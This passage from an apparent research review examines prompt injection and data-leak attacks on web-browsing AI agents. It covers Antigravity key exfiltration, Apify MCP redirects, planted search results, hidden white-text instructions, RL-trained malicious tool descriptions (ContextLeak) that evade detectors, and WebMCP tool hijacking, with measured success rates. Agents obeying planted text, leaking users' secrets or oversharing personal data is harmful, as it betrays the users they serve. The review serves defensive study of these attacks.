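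CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* reports that the firm Pillar Security told Google in January 2026 about a different prompt injection attack, which let an attacker run code on the user's machine. Google patched the flaw on 28 February and paid a reward. Google's tutorial for the later Antigravity 2.0 shows the program asking for permission before it starts the browser subagent, and describes settings for reviewing commands and for allowing or blocking web addresses in each project. Google does not present these features as a response to PromptArmor, and the tutorial does not test whether they would stop the attack PromptArmor reported.

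*Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026), published in June by the AI security company 0DIN, describes the best-documented later case of researchers getting data out of Antigravity. The researchers put a fake error log in a web page's title, followed by a supposed repair procedure. A user asked Antigravity to do what the page said. The agent read a secret key from the computer's settings and put it in the address of an image on the attackers' server. When the chat loaded the image, it sent the key to that server. The agent had asked the user for approval, but its description left out both the command and the destination.

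That test is less useful for judging authorisation, because the user told the agent to do what the page said and so left much of the decision to the page's author. It is still good evidence that Antigravity could leak a key about seven months after PromptArmor's report.

According to a guide to Antigravity's security on the website Agentpedia, the security firm FireTail documented a similar leak of source code in March 2026, using invisible characters in a code file. The guide also says that webhook.site was still on the default list. This account is less certain because it is second-hand, and Google's own documentation would be better evidence of what the list contained.

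### A second address through Apify

Apify supplies tools for collecting data from websites. Its MCP server lets an agent read web pages, run collection jobs in the user's Apify account and read the stored results. Pluto Security says the server has more than 100,000 users a month, many of them in research, sales and other work outside software development.

In Pluto's recorded demonstration, a user asked an agent to inspect a GitHub issue, a discussion entry about a software project. The agent fetched the issue's text with Apify's page reader. The text included an instruction to use the page reader again with a different address, and the agent did so. This was a new request written by the model, not a redirect of the first, and Apify carried it out through the user's account.

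This happened in all eight of Pluto's controlled trials with the same planted text. If the trials were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate with that text and set-up is about 63% to 100%. Pluto also got an agent in Cursor, another coding program, to make tool calls chosen by the attacker, but acknowledges that reliability varied with the model and the prompt.

Pluto's text, like an advertised service, depended on an agent accepting an address from a page and sending a request there. An advertised service also gives the agent a reason to send the request, while Pluto's text included no offer or cover story.

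It is debatable whether the second request went beyond what the user asked for. A user who asks an agent to inspect a bug report might expect it to open a linked error log, just as the dental agent could open pages from its search results. But in Pluto's trials, only the planted text gave the agent a reason to visit the second address, and the request used the victim's Apify account, where it could use up paid computing time.

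Pluto also warns that a page could use the same method to interrupt the user's collection jobs or steal data. Data theft would require the agent to have private data in its context and to receive a further instruction to include it in the request. The eight trials tested whether a page could control where the agent went next, so they do not measure how often an agent would send private data there.

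### The dispute over responsibility

Apify closed Pluto's report without treating the behaviour as a fault in its server. According to Pluto, Apify called it part of a broader, "probably unsolvable" problem with autonomous agents. Apify said users could confine the agent to a restricted environment, approve every action, or accept the risk of letting it act alone on the open web.

Pluto accepts that the technical problem is real but objects to making users responsible for it. People install such a connector for speed and autonomy, and approving every call removes much of both. Without approval, the remaining safeguard is the model's ability to distinguish the user's wishes from a stranger's instructions, and the planted text has already misled that model. Pluto recommends setting limits outside the model by separating web reading from actions in the user's account and asking for confirmation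 when web content introduces a new destination.

The way MCP works gives Apify's position some support. Apify's server receives a tool call containing an address, and the call looks the same whether the address came from the user or from a web page. The program that runs the agent has access to the conversation, so it is better placed to track where the address came from. Apify could not record the source on its own.

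But Apify decides which tools to put behind one connection. That connection can supply all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta by itself, because it reads untrusted pages, sends requests to outside addresses and gives access to any private data the user has stored in the account. Apify could separate these functions by default, even if nobody can make the model reliable.

Apify's second option, asking users to approve every action, reduces the risk from prompt injection but doesn't remove it. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety*, a guide to using agents with MCP, warns that agents acting without approval are vulnerable to prompt injection, but also that people may approve harmful actions because they trust the agent too much.

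Apify did fix two ordinary software faults that Pluto had reported earlier. One tool was supposed to fetch only trusted documentation, but it checked only the start of each address, so an attacker could get past the check with a longer address that began the same way. *CVE-2026-46341* (2026), a public vulnerability record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists this fault as fixed in version 0.9.21. Apify removed the other tool, which could be made to fetch pages from private networks.

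These faults had clear fixes because a programmer can write an exact rule for them, such as requiring the address to belong to Apify. The server has no equally exact rule for determining whether a user wanted a second page opened. INCIBE's record supports Pluto's account of the first software fault, but Pluto is the only source for the eight trials.

### No confirmed victims

Published accounts of these cases do not identify anyone who lost money or data. Zscaler's test payments involved no real funds, and PromptArmor and Pluto ran demonstrations. Losses may have gone unnoticed or untraced, since a developer might overlook a $3 charge, and someone whose cloud credentials are stolen may never learn which page led to the theft.

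The closest thing to a victim's account is *COMPROMISED MCP KEY*, a post on Google's developer forum. The post describes Antigravity's browser opening addresses nobody had requested, ending up on an advertising site and downloading a file. It attributes this to a hidden instruction, but nobody appears to have independently confirmed that explanation. A wrong link followed by an advertising redirect could have had the same result.

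Some news coverage of Zscaler's research implies actual losses. SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* describes no payments by agents outside Zscaler's test, though its headline reads as a report of successful thefts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* makes clear that the results came from Zscaler's own sandbox.

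The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) goes further than the SecurityWeek headline. The entry's AI-generated text states that the campaigns caused "financial losses" and classes the harm as having already occurred, but Zscaler documents no such loss. A researcher who counted incidents from the database without checking the original report would include a harm that nobody has shown to have happened.

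### How much a case report can establish

A case report can establish that an attack works from beginning to end in at least one set-up. PromptArmor's report, for instance, shows that a hidden offer could get credentials out of Antigravity despite a file restriction and a list of permitted sites. One successful demonstration is enough to show that those two safeguards are insufficient.

Estimating how often people will be harmed takes more. For a single task, the chance of a loss is the product of three probabilities:

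P(loss) = P(the agent reads the page) × P(the model attempts the harmful action, if it reads the page) × P(the action succeeds, if the model attempts it)

In the PromptArmor and Pluto demonstrations, the first probability was one because the user gave the agent the page. Zscaler's test mainly concerns the second probability, but it gives no reliable figure because it did not include repeated trials. Zscaler also raised the third probability by giving the agent a payment tool with no spending limit. None of these cases shows the first probability for ordinary browsing, and scans of live websites give only a partial answer because they mostly searched for blunt commands.

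Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Zscaler lists the names under which its product detects the threats, PromptArmor advertises a service that monitors AI suppliers, and Pluto invites readers to book a meeting. These companies have more reason to publish a successful attack than a failed one, so the published cases probably overstate how easily attacks succeed. Commercial interest may also affect the wording. Zscaler describes its sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact", although no real money moved.

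These incentives are a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks work at all. PromptArmor published screenshots of the steps in its attack, and Rehberger found related leaks in the same product. Zscaler also reported that 22 of the 26 models did not pay, a result that does little to help sell its product.

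## Experiments with planted search results

Controlled experiments can measure how often an agent that has read a planted page does what the page's author wanted, a rate that case reports don't include. Researchers put a page among an agent's search results, run many tasks, and usually compare the outcomes with runs on clean results. In most of these experiments the agent can only write an answer, so the harm is a false claim or a bad recommendation. One experiment also measured whether the agent sent private data to a stranger.

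### Accepting a false claim

In *Poisoning the Well*, the business software company Salesforce tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released in 2025. The agents answered 641 questions from BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that usually take several searches to answer. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong answer that another model had given and generated an authoritative-sounding document to support it. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final answer matched the wrong one exactly.

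Salesforce first inserted the document directly into the results of one of each agent's first five searches. The agents gave the planted answer to about 80% of questions, and it made little difference which search contained the document. Their accuracy fell from just over 20% with clean documents to almost zero. They also searched less and reported more confidence, although they often found nothing to support the answer.

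In a more realistic test, Salesforce mixed the planted documents with more than 100,000 clean ones, and the agent had to find documents itself using BM25, a standard keyword search method. When each planted document matched every detail of a question, gpt-oss-120b gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. Attackers rarely know a user's exact question, so Salesforce also tried three less specific documents per question, each supporting a single fact. The agent then gave the planted answer 18.5% of the time.

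The fall from about 80% to 22.9% suggests that the attack depends heavily on whether the agent retrieves the planted document. If the document was equally persuasive in both tests, gpt-oss-120b came across it for only about 29% of the questions. The choice of questions also favoured the attacker, because an agent that gets four in five wrong anyway seldom has a correct answer to compare with the planted one.

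Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, used real Google results instead. They built 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, bias, harmful output, advertising and prompt injection. In each case, they took five genuine results for an ordinary question and added one unreliable website, written by a model, to the end of the list. They added the website only to the agent's first search, so an agent that kept searching had a chance to find contrary evidence. They ran every case three times, on 17 models and three agent designs.

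The agent's design made a large difference to how often attacks succeeded. The table gives the attack success rate for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. This is the share of trials in which the agent did what the planted text was meant to make it do.

| Agent design | How it searches | All five risks | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search workflow | Once, using the user's exact words | 90.5% | 88.9% | 96.7% |
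| Tool calling | When the model chooses, up to three times | 77.8% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| Deep research | In up to three rounds, after splitting up the question | 57.4% | 9.4% | 77.2% |

Deep research removed nearly all of the planted commands but left most of the false claims. Dong and colleagues made the false claims about the period after the models' training data ended, so the models could not check them from memory and had to rely on whatever else they found.

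Much of the benefit of deep research came from searching more, since the tool-calling agent usually stopped too early on its own. When the researchers forced GPT-4.1-mini to make nine searches, attack success fell to 36.7% with tool calling and 46.2% with deep research.

Other models did far better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling had the lowest overall rate, 4.6%, and GPT-5 with tool calling followed none of the planted prompt injections. The researchers ran these tests between September and November 2025, and the developers have since replaced all three models.

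Dong and colleagues selected the cases by first testing them on a small model, Qwen3-8B. They kept a case only if that model gave the harmful answer with the planted site and not without it. This removes questions that would have gone wrong anyway. But because every case had already worked on at least one model, the rates would probably be lower for a random sample of bad websites.

A warning about unreliable websites in the agent's instructions did little to reduce attack success. A separate filter, also running on GPT-4.1-mini, caught 44.2% of the planted sites and cut attack success by about half. GPT-4.1-mini could therefore recognise many of these sites when that was its only task, but it often failed to screen them out while answering a question.

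### Recommending what a page promotes

Of the five risks Dong and colleagues studied, advertising is the closest to the case of an advertised service. GPT-4.1-mini gave the promotional answer in 92.8% of advertising trials with the search workflow and 70.0% with tool calling.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested which kinds of planted material lead agents to recommend a brand. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and chose a brand for an imaginary attacker to promote in each. The agents could search as often as they liked. The researchers replaced either the top result or the top three of up to ten real Google results with planted material. Each of 13 models answered every question once with clean results and once with each of six kinds of planted material, for 308 runs per model.

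| Planted material | Average for 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden command to the agent | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false claim worded as a fact | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False claim only in the extract shown by the search engine | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A page posing as an institution, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

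Hidden commands almost never worked, which is consistent with the low success rate in Khodayari and colleagues' 5,200 summarising trials. Pages that supplied false evidence and let the agent draw its own conclusion succeeded much more often.

Across all six kinds of material, the success rate was 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini, 7.6% for Grok 4.3, 9.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 21.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini also judged whether each answer recommended the brand. This could have biased the verdicts in favour of its own answers, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict on every answer in a sample.

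These rates leave out some of the influence. The researchers also scored how far each answer moved towards the attacker's aim, compared with the same model's answer from clean results. When the chain of citing pages did not lead to a recommendation, 15% of answers still moved at least 0.3 towards that aim on a scale from 0 to 1.

The software around a model can make it more or less vulnerable. Instructions to check sources and look for injected text lowered the rate from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Running the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, made Gemini 3 Flash much more likely to trust a page posing as an institution, and DeepSeek V4 Flash less likely. Chen and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

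A low rate on ordinary products did not guarantee a low rate on software for agents. In a smaller test, the researchers asked for a "skill", an add-on that gives an agent a new ability, for use with OpenClaw. Three planted pages recommended a skill that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini endorsed it in all ten scenarios and supplied the command to install it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. But Claude also failed to give a useful answer in all ten scenarios without planted pages, and in eight of them it rejected OpenClaw or the idea of installing skills for it. Its perfect score therefore partly reflects a reluctance to recommend any OpenClaw skill.

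The researchers repeated the attack in 18 cases across OpenClaw and two other systems. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented skill in 17 cases, the newer GPT-5.5 in 16 and Claude in none. Of these tests, this one is the closest to an agent finding an unfamiliar service during a task, because the invented skill is a service the agent discovers. It covers few cases, though, and measures only whether the agents recommended the skill, as they did not install anything.

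A person who follows bad advice can still lose money. Dong and colleagues cite a social media thread by a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from a fraudulent GitHub page. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500.

### Sending out company data

Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, tested whether a web page could make an agent give away a secret. The researchers, from Smart Labs AI, Open Hippo and the University of Augsburg, built an agent with one tool that searched a company's internal documents and another that fetched web pages.

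1. A user asked the agent to summarise a blog post.
2. The agent fetched the post, which contained part of a Wikipedia article and an instruction in white text on a white background.
3. Following the instruction, the agent looked up a secret about a company project in the internal documents.
4. It added the secret to a web address and opened that address with the tool it had used to read the post.
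5. The researchers' server recorded the request, and the secret with it.

The user had authorised only the summary.

Rall and colleagues wrote 89 versions of the instruction and put each into 12 forms, including the original wording, a Hindi translation and several kinds of encoding. They tried every combination once on each of 28 models, for 1,068 attempts per model. Grok 4 sent out the secret in 72.4% of attempts, Mercury in 29.1%, Qwen3 235B in 28.3% and Llama 4 Scout in 14.8%. The rate was 6.0% for Claude 3 Haiku and 1.2% for GPT-4.1 nano. Seventeen models sent it in less than 5% of attempts, and six, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, never did. A model's size didn't predict how often it sent the secret.

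The unaltered wording worked best, succeeding in more than 12% of attempts across all models. Some encodings almost always failed and lowered the averages, so an attacker who used only the best wording could expect a higher success rate than the average. Several of the most effective versions came from attacks that had been public since 2023.

The researchers report no runs with a page without planted instructions, but this matters little because an agent is very unlikely to send the secret to their server by chance. A more useful control would have been runs in which the user requested the same steps. Without it, a score of zero could mean that a model resisted the instruction or that it could not complete the sequence of tool calls. This ambiguity is a particular concern for the smallest models.

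The agent had no protection beyond the model's own training. Developers have since replaced the main models in the test, including Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues' figure for Grok 4.3 is lower, but it concerns recommendations based on false evidence, so it does not show that xAI fixed the problem. Zscaler's payment test on 26 models also involved an action, but Rall and colleagues' figures are more informative because they come from over a thousand attempts per model.

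### Why several pages work better than one

An agent that keeps searching can reduce the influence of a planted page, because it finds genuine pages that contradict the false claim and the planted page becomes one source among many. When Dong and colleagues gave agents fewer genuine results alongside the planted site, the attacks succeeded more often.

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 34 studies of agents that search the web, especially those that search in many rounds and write a report with citations. In one of these studies, researchers testing an attack called Breadcrumbing found that follow-up searches often dilute the effect of a single planted page. The attack succeeds considerably more often if the attacker can add an entry to the results of every search and make the entries support one another, so that each new search appears to confirm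 the planted claims. Luo and colleagues conclude that an attacker's success depends on how many pages they can place in each round of searching, rather than on the total.

Cross-checking fails here because it treats agreement between sources as evidence that a claim is true, and one attacker can write all the sources. HAE-GEO, another study from the survey, tested ten agents on a collection of 72,039 clean pages and 770 planted ones. The agents became worse at recognising suspicious evidence when the planted pages supported each other. When told to be careful, the agents checked more but rarely gave up a claim they had already accepted.

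Chen and colleagues measured how adding planted pages affected Gemini 3 Flash's recommendations. One planted page led to a recommendation in 39% of cases, two different pages in 55% and three in 77%. Repeating the same page had almost no effect, as the agent responded to what looked like independent sources. A page's position in the results also made almost no difference.

Three planted pages that agree with each other can still fail to sway an agent if honest pages contradict them. Luo and colleagues tested this in 3,520 runs of an agent that researched which product to buy. They invented five products in each of 20 categories, so no model could know them beforehand, and wrote honest reviews that made one product clearly the best. With only these reviews, the agent chose the best product every time. The researchers then added three pages promoting the third-best product.

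| What the three planted pages did | 18 honest pages per category | 6 honest pages per category |
|---|---|---|
| Called the product the best | 0% | 6% |
| Called it the best and told AI assistants to rank it first | 5% | 1% |
| Introduced an invented measure of quality on which it led | 16% | 28% |

The percentages are the share of runs in which the agent chose the promoted product. Honest reviews contradicted the claim that the product was the best, but no honest page mentioned the invented measure, so none contradicted it. The planted buying guide that introduced the measure did not name the product. In most runs the agent then searched for the measure by name, and the results included the attacker's other pages. A detector that looked for commands to AI systems flagged none of these pages.

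Newer models were also susceptible. When there were few honest pages, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the promoted product in 47.5% of runs and Kimi K3 in 30%, compared with 7.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Differences in the competing pages probably explain why three pages that simply praised a product failed in Luo and colleagues' experiment, while Chen and colleagues' planted pages had a 77% success rate. Chen and colleagues' pages took the top three places and promoted brands that the genuine results had little reason to discuss. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the honest pages reviewed the promoted product and ranked it third.

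### From retrieved to obeyed

An agent can retrieve and cite a planted page without doing what the page's author wanted. In every run of Luo and colleagues' experiment, the agents read the pages that called the product the best. They cited those pages in at least 99% of runs but chose the product in no more than 6%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mentioned the invented measure in all its reports but put the promoted product in its top two in 7.5% of them.

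For this reason, a high citation rate is weak evidence of a successful attack. The survey describes an attack called WARP, in which researchers changed about 13 words on a single forum or question-and-answer page. Agents retrieved the page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. A small edit can therefore reach the reader with a citation attached, but the figures do not measure how often it changed the report's conclusion.

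Recommending a service is also very different from acting on it. An agent looking for dental insurance quotes might only read about an unfamiliar service, or it might mention the service, recommend it or send it the user's details. Dong, Chen and Luo and their colleagues measured what agents wrote. Rall and colleagues measured data leaving the agent, but they used an explicit command, whereas a dishonest insurance site might use a plausible form. None of these experiments tested whether an agent would fill in such a form with a real user's details.

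### The chance of being retrieved

Most of these rates assume that the planted page has already reached the agent.

| Study | How the agent met the planted page | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Researchers added it to real search results | 2025, mostly replaced since |
| Chen and colleagues | Researchers put it at the top of real search results | Mostly early 2026, many replaced since |
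| Salesforce | Researchers inserted it, then let keyword search find it among 100,000 documents | Two open models from 2025 |
| Rall and colleagues | Researchers sent the agent straight to it | 2025 and earlier, mostly replaced since |
| Luo and colleagues | Keyword search found it among 360 honest pages | Recent models from summer and autumn 2026 |

Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the search engine returns at least one planted page for every search the attacker targets, but they did not measure how likely that is. Luo and colleagues' agents found the planted pages in nearly every run, but the collection was tiny and each search returned four results. Salesforce's test is more demanding, but it uses a keyword search over a fixed collection, which lacks the spam controls and competition of a commercial search engine.

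Unreliable pages do rank highly in real web searches. In a large sample of searches resembling those of ordinary users, Dong and colleagues found that 380 of 8,933 top-ranked results (4.3%) came from content farms or similar low-quality sites. They also put 1,000 health questions to an agent running on Qwen3-8B, with and without search. Turning search on changed the agent's yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. The researchers didn't plant any pages, so these tests show how bad pages reach agents in general but don't measure how easily a particular attacker could get a page to rank.

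An attacker may not need to compete for a search ranking. WARP used pages that agents already retrieved often and that anyone could edit or comment on. Luo and colleagues consider using such pages more effective than publishing new ones. But the WARP researchers ran the complete attack only in a simulation with open-source agents. For OpenAI's and Google's commercial research products, they examined only which pages the products retrieved and cited.

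None of the 34 studies in the survey tested planted pages from beginning to end on a commercial deep research product. One reason is ethical, since a page that ranked high enough to fool the researchers' agent would also reach other people. Dong and colleagues give the same reason for simulating their search results.

The chance that an agent retrieves a planted page probably varies widely with the subject. A planted page about dental insurance has to outrank the pages of established companies, and an agent that finds it will usually find theirs too. On an obscure subject, fewer pages compete with the planted one and fewer contradict its false claims. The fake documentation that Zscaler found had both advantages because the software package it described did not exist, and honest publishers had no reason to write about it.

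## Why sending user data to a service found on the web is risky

When an agent finds an unfamiliar service during a task, most of its information about the service comes from the operator, who writes the name, the description and the list of details to submit. The agent then decides how much of the user's data to send. Agents send too much even when no one is attacking them, and nobody can take the data back.

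### How agents learn of services

An agent can find a service in several ways, few of which include an independent check of what the operator does with user data.

| Route | Who writes the entry | Who checks it | What the agent knows of the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | The site's owner | The search engine filters out some spam but doesn't examine how a service handles data | A web address and the page's own claims |
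| Documentation | Whoever publishes the guide | Usually only the publisher | A good deal if the guide is on the site of a company the user chose, otherwise little |
| Files for agents, such as llms.txt, a site summary meant for language models | The site's owner | Usually nobody else | The same as for any other page on the site |
| Tool registries | The tool's developer | Varies by registry | An account name, a description and perhaps a number of users |
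| WebMCP | The site's developer, or anyone whose code runs on the page | Usually nobody else | The page's address and the tool's description |

A web address is weak evidence of who runs a service. Anyone can register one, and the certificate that lets a browser encrypt the connection often proves only that the operator controls the address. A tool registry may check a publisher's account, but that check doesn't show what happens to data after a tool receives it. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can publish a malicious tool on public platforms such as MCP.so and Skillsmp.

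WebMCP is the newest of these routes. It lets an agent discover a service's tools by opening a web page, whereas with ordinary MCP a user or developer normally connects the agent to a tool supplier in advance. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, a draft specification, describes how a page can offer tools directly to an agent in the user's browser. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a list of inputs. A shop could offer a stock-search tool, for example, so that the agent need not work out which box on the page to type into. The draft is not an official web standard, but in June 2026 Google invited developers to sign up for a trial in Chrome 149.

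### How a description affects what a service receives

A tool's inputs are called parameters. A weather tool might have one for the place and one for the date. The operator chooses the parameters and can include some that the task does not require.

In *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a Microsoft presentation, Huang (2025) adapts an example from the WebMCP proposal. A user asks for a dress without giving a size, and the agent supplies the size from what it already knows about the user. A tool with parameters for size and price would be harmless, but Huang's version adds age, pregnancy and location. If the agent filled those in, the shop could build a profile of the user even if the user never gave a name.

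Huang's example is invented, but it shows a real difference between agents and people. A person seeing a question about pregnancy on a dress shop's form might wonder why it was there and leave it blank. An agent can answer the question before the user knows about it.

Even if a tool's developer is honest, an agent may send more data than the tool needs when the tool's description is vague. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a travel-booking tool that requests "relevant user data" in its description without specifying which data, so the agent has to guess.

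The invented dental quote service could offer a WebMCP tool with five required parameters: name, date of birth, sex, postcode and dental history. The agent could not call the tool properly without all five, although an age band and a region might be enough for a rough price. The operator chooses which parameters to mark as required, so the marking is not evidence that a quote depends on each detail. PromptArmor's page for Antigravity also listed cloud credentials as a requirement.

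### Agents that share too much without an attack

In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) measured how often models send tools more information than the tools need. They wrote 20 everyday requests that contained personal information and marked in advance which details each tool needed. With ordinary instructions, between 81% and 88% of the tool calls made by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B contained at least one unnecessary detail. When asked about the weather near a cardiology appointment, one model sent the weather service a full street address and a note about the appointment, although the service needed only the city.

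Explicit privacy instructions with examples lowered the rate to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama. All three models are now old, and 20 requests is a small sample. Some of the labels are also debatable, though the one in the weather example is much less so. Li and Xu counted a calendar entry with "Couples Counseling" and the counsellor's name as oversharing, but a user with several appointments that week might want that title.

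Agents can also reveal personal facts through what they click. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 180 shopping tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites, each with background material that mixed relevant and irrelevant facts. In one example, a user with diabetes wants glucose test strips, and the material also mentions a divorce. An agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by choosing a product filter for divorced people.

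Roh and colleagues ran every task with three OpenAI models in two agent programs, for 1,080 runs, and found oversharing in every combination. On Amazon, GPT-4o in a program called Browser-Use disclosed an irrelevant fact outright 905 times through clicks and similar actions, compared with 182 times in typed text. A filter that checks only what an agent types would miss most of these disclosures. The totals do not measure how serious the disclosures were, because the researchers counted minor preferences, such as wanting Bluetooth, along with facts about health and marriage.

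Roh and colleagues also told the agent not to use irrelevant information, and the oversharing rate rose from 58.9% to 86.0% in a small test with 13 invented users. This seems to conflict with Li and Xu's result, but Li and Xu gave concrete examples of what to leave out, while Roh and colleagues used a single general sentence. Neither study establishes how current models would respond.

Commercial products have made the same mistake. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* describes a test in September 2025 in which Perplexity's Comet browser copied a user's conversation history into another company's search box. Brave makes a competing browser, and its researchers worked on the Amazon and eBay study. The test is a single recorded case, so it doesn't show how often Comet did this.

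### ContextLeak: a tool written to collect the conversation

Jia and colleagues studied attacks in which an attacker writes a tool's description to obtain the user's data. For the attack to work, the agent must choose the malicious tool, copy private material into the tool's inputs and run it. The tool's code then sends those inputs to the attacker. Earlier research had covered the choice of tool and the malicious code, so Jia and colleagues concentrated on getting the agent to copy the material.

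They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, to teach a small open model to write tool names and descriptions. The training had four steps:

1. The model wrote a candidate name and description.
2. The researchers added this tool to the list of a test agent working for one of 800 simulated users.
3. A candidate scored nothing if the agent ignored it. If the agent chose it, the candidate scored one point plus up to one more, depending on how completely the agent had copied the user's data into the inputs.
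4. The researchers updated the model to favour high-scoring candidates and repeated the process for 300 rounds.

The resulting descriptions presented the tool as a normal first step and the user's information as something it needed to work correctly, rather than relying on open commands to hand over data.

Jia and colleagues then tested the tools on 200 new simulated users. They measured copying with an edit-distance score:

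similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

The number of edits counts the small pieces of text someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the tool's input into the original. A score of 1 means an exact copy. The scores below are averages over the cases where the agent chose the tool.

| Agent's model | Chose the tool aimed at the user's request | Similarity | Chose the tool aimed at the conversation history | Similarity |
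|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, used in training | 92% | 0.99 | 89% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 0.98 | 65% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 0.91 | 65% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 0.95 | 67% | 0.91 |

The attack worked on models that were not used in the training, so an attacker would not need to know which model a victim used. Once an agent chose the tool, it usually copied the private text almost word for word.

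In a separate test, Jia and colleagues tried 100 malicious tools on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each malicious tool was offered alongside 19 others, and Claude Code chose it in 22 cases, with an average similarity of 0.77. They suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow tool descriptions more closely, but Claude Code's result does not fit this pattern well. The set-up also differed from the one used for the models in the table, so the gap between them and Claude Code may not come from the models alone.

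Jia and colleagues gave four existing detectors the names and descriptions of 200 malicious tools, and each detector missed at least 97% of them. One of the four, a scanner made for MCP tools, missed all 200. An honest tool might also need the conversation history, so the description alone may not be enough to tell it from a malicious one.

### WebMCP tools that appear during a task

In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested malicious tools on web pages. They assumed that the attacker controlled third-party code, such as an advertising script, on an otherwise legitimate page. The agents had to save an article, email a sales report, check out at an online shop or update a graphics driver. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker's server.

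| What the attacker did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered a malicious tool under a genuine tool's name before the genuine one loaded | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Removed a genuine tool and reused its name | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Described the malicious tool as a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
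| Put the instruction in a description of 1,203 words | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
| Added a tool with a neutral name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |

When an attacker took over a genuine tool's name, the agents had almost no way to notice, and nearly all of them sent the data. The user might notice because the task usually failed, but Lee and colleagues point out that a more careful attacker could return a normal-looking result so that the task continued. Describing the tool as a required step succeeded less often but seldom disrupted the task, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

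The zero in the last row is mildly reassuring. Agents did not call an unfamiliar tool merely because it was available. The attack needed wording that gave them a reason to call it.

Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of labelling a tool "read-only", meaning that it changes nothing. Across all four tasks, the label alone succeeded only 6% of the time. They report that it raised the average success rate to 87% in a follow-up test in one scenario, but the tool in that test also had a name suggesting a company audit. The neutral tool used for comparison had a different name, so the name may explain much of the effect.

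The agents ran outside a normal browser and used a substitute for Chrome's version of WebMCP, so the rates could differ in Chrome. Lee and colleagues also tried simple restrictions outside the model on which tools could register and what data they could receive. The agents still called the malicious tools in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker.

### What carries over to services found on the web

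In both studies, the malicious tool was already on the agent's list of tools. An agent using a service from the web first has to find it through a search result or a link, and often has to fill in a form or compose a request itself. The studies' success rates therefore do not estimate how often an agent searching for dental quotes would give away a user's details.

Agents may also treat a tool description differently from a web page. In the dental agent's context, the list of tools appears next to the developer's instructions, while a page's text arrives as a lower-ranked tool result. WebMCP blurs this distinction because a stranger's page can supply the tool description. Developers can choose where in the context to put that description. According to the documentation for agent-browser, a program that lets agents operate a browser, neither MCP nor WebMCP requires it to go into the developer's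 instructions.

The two most successful WebMCP attacks are of little use to a dishonest quote service, because they replace a genuine tool on someone else's site and the service already controls its own. The attack that described a tool as a required step and ContextLeak are more relevant. Both indicate that whoever writes a tool's description can influence whether an agent uses the tool and what it puts in the inputs, without any obvious attack wording. The dental page works the same way, because its author presents the user's full details as a normal requirement for a quote.

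### Google's guidance on WebMCP

In June, Google (2026) published initial security guidance for developers of browser agents. Google warns that instructions can be hidden in a tool's name, description or parameters, or appear in the tool's output. Instructions can appear in the output even on a trustworthy site, for example when a tool returns comments written by strangers. Google considers it impossible to guarantee safety inside the model.

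Google recommends that developers restrict an agent to sites relevant to the task and have it ask the user to confirm actions where needed. An agent should give a tool personal information only when the tool strictly requires it. A second model, whose input excludes the untrusted page, can check whether a planned tool call matches the user's request.

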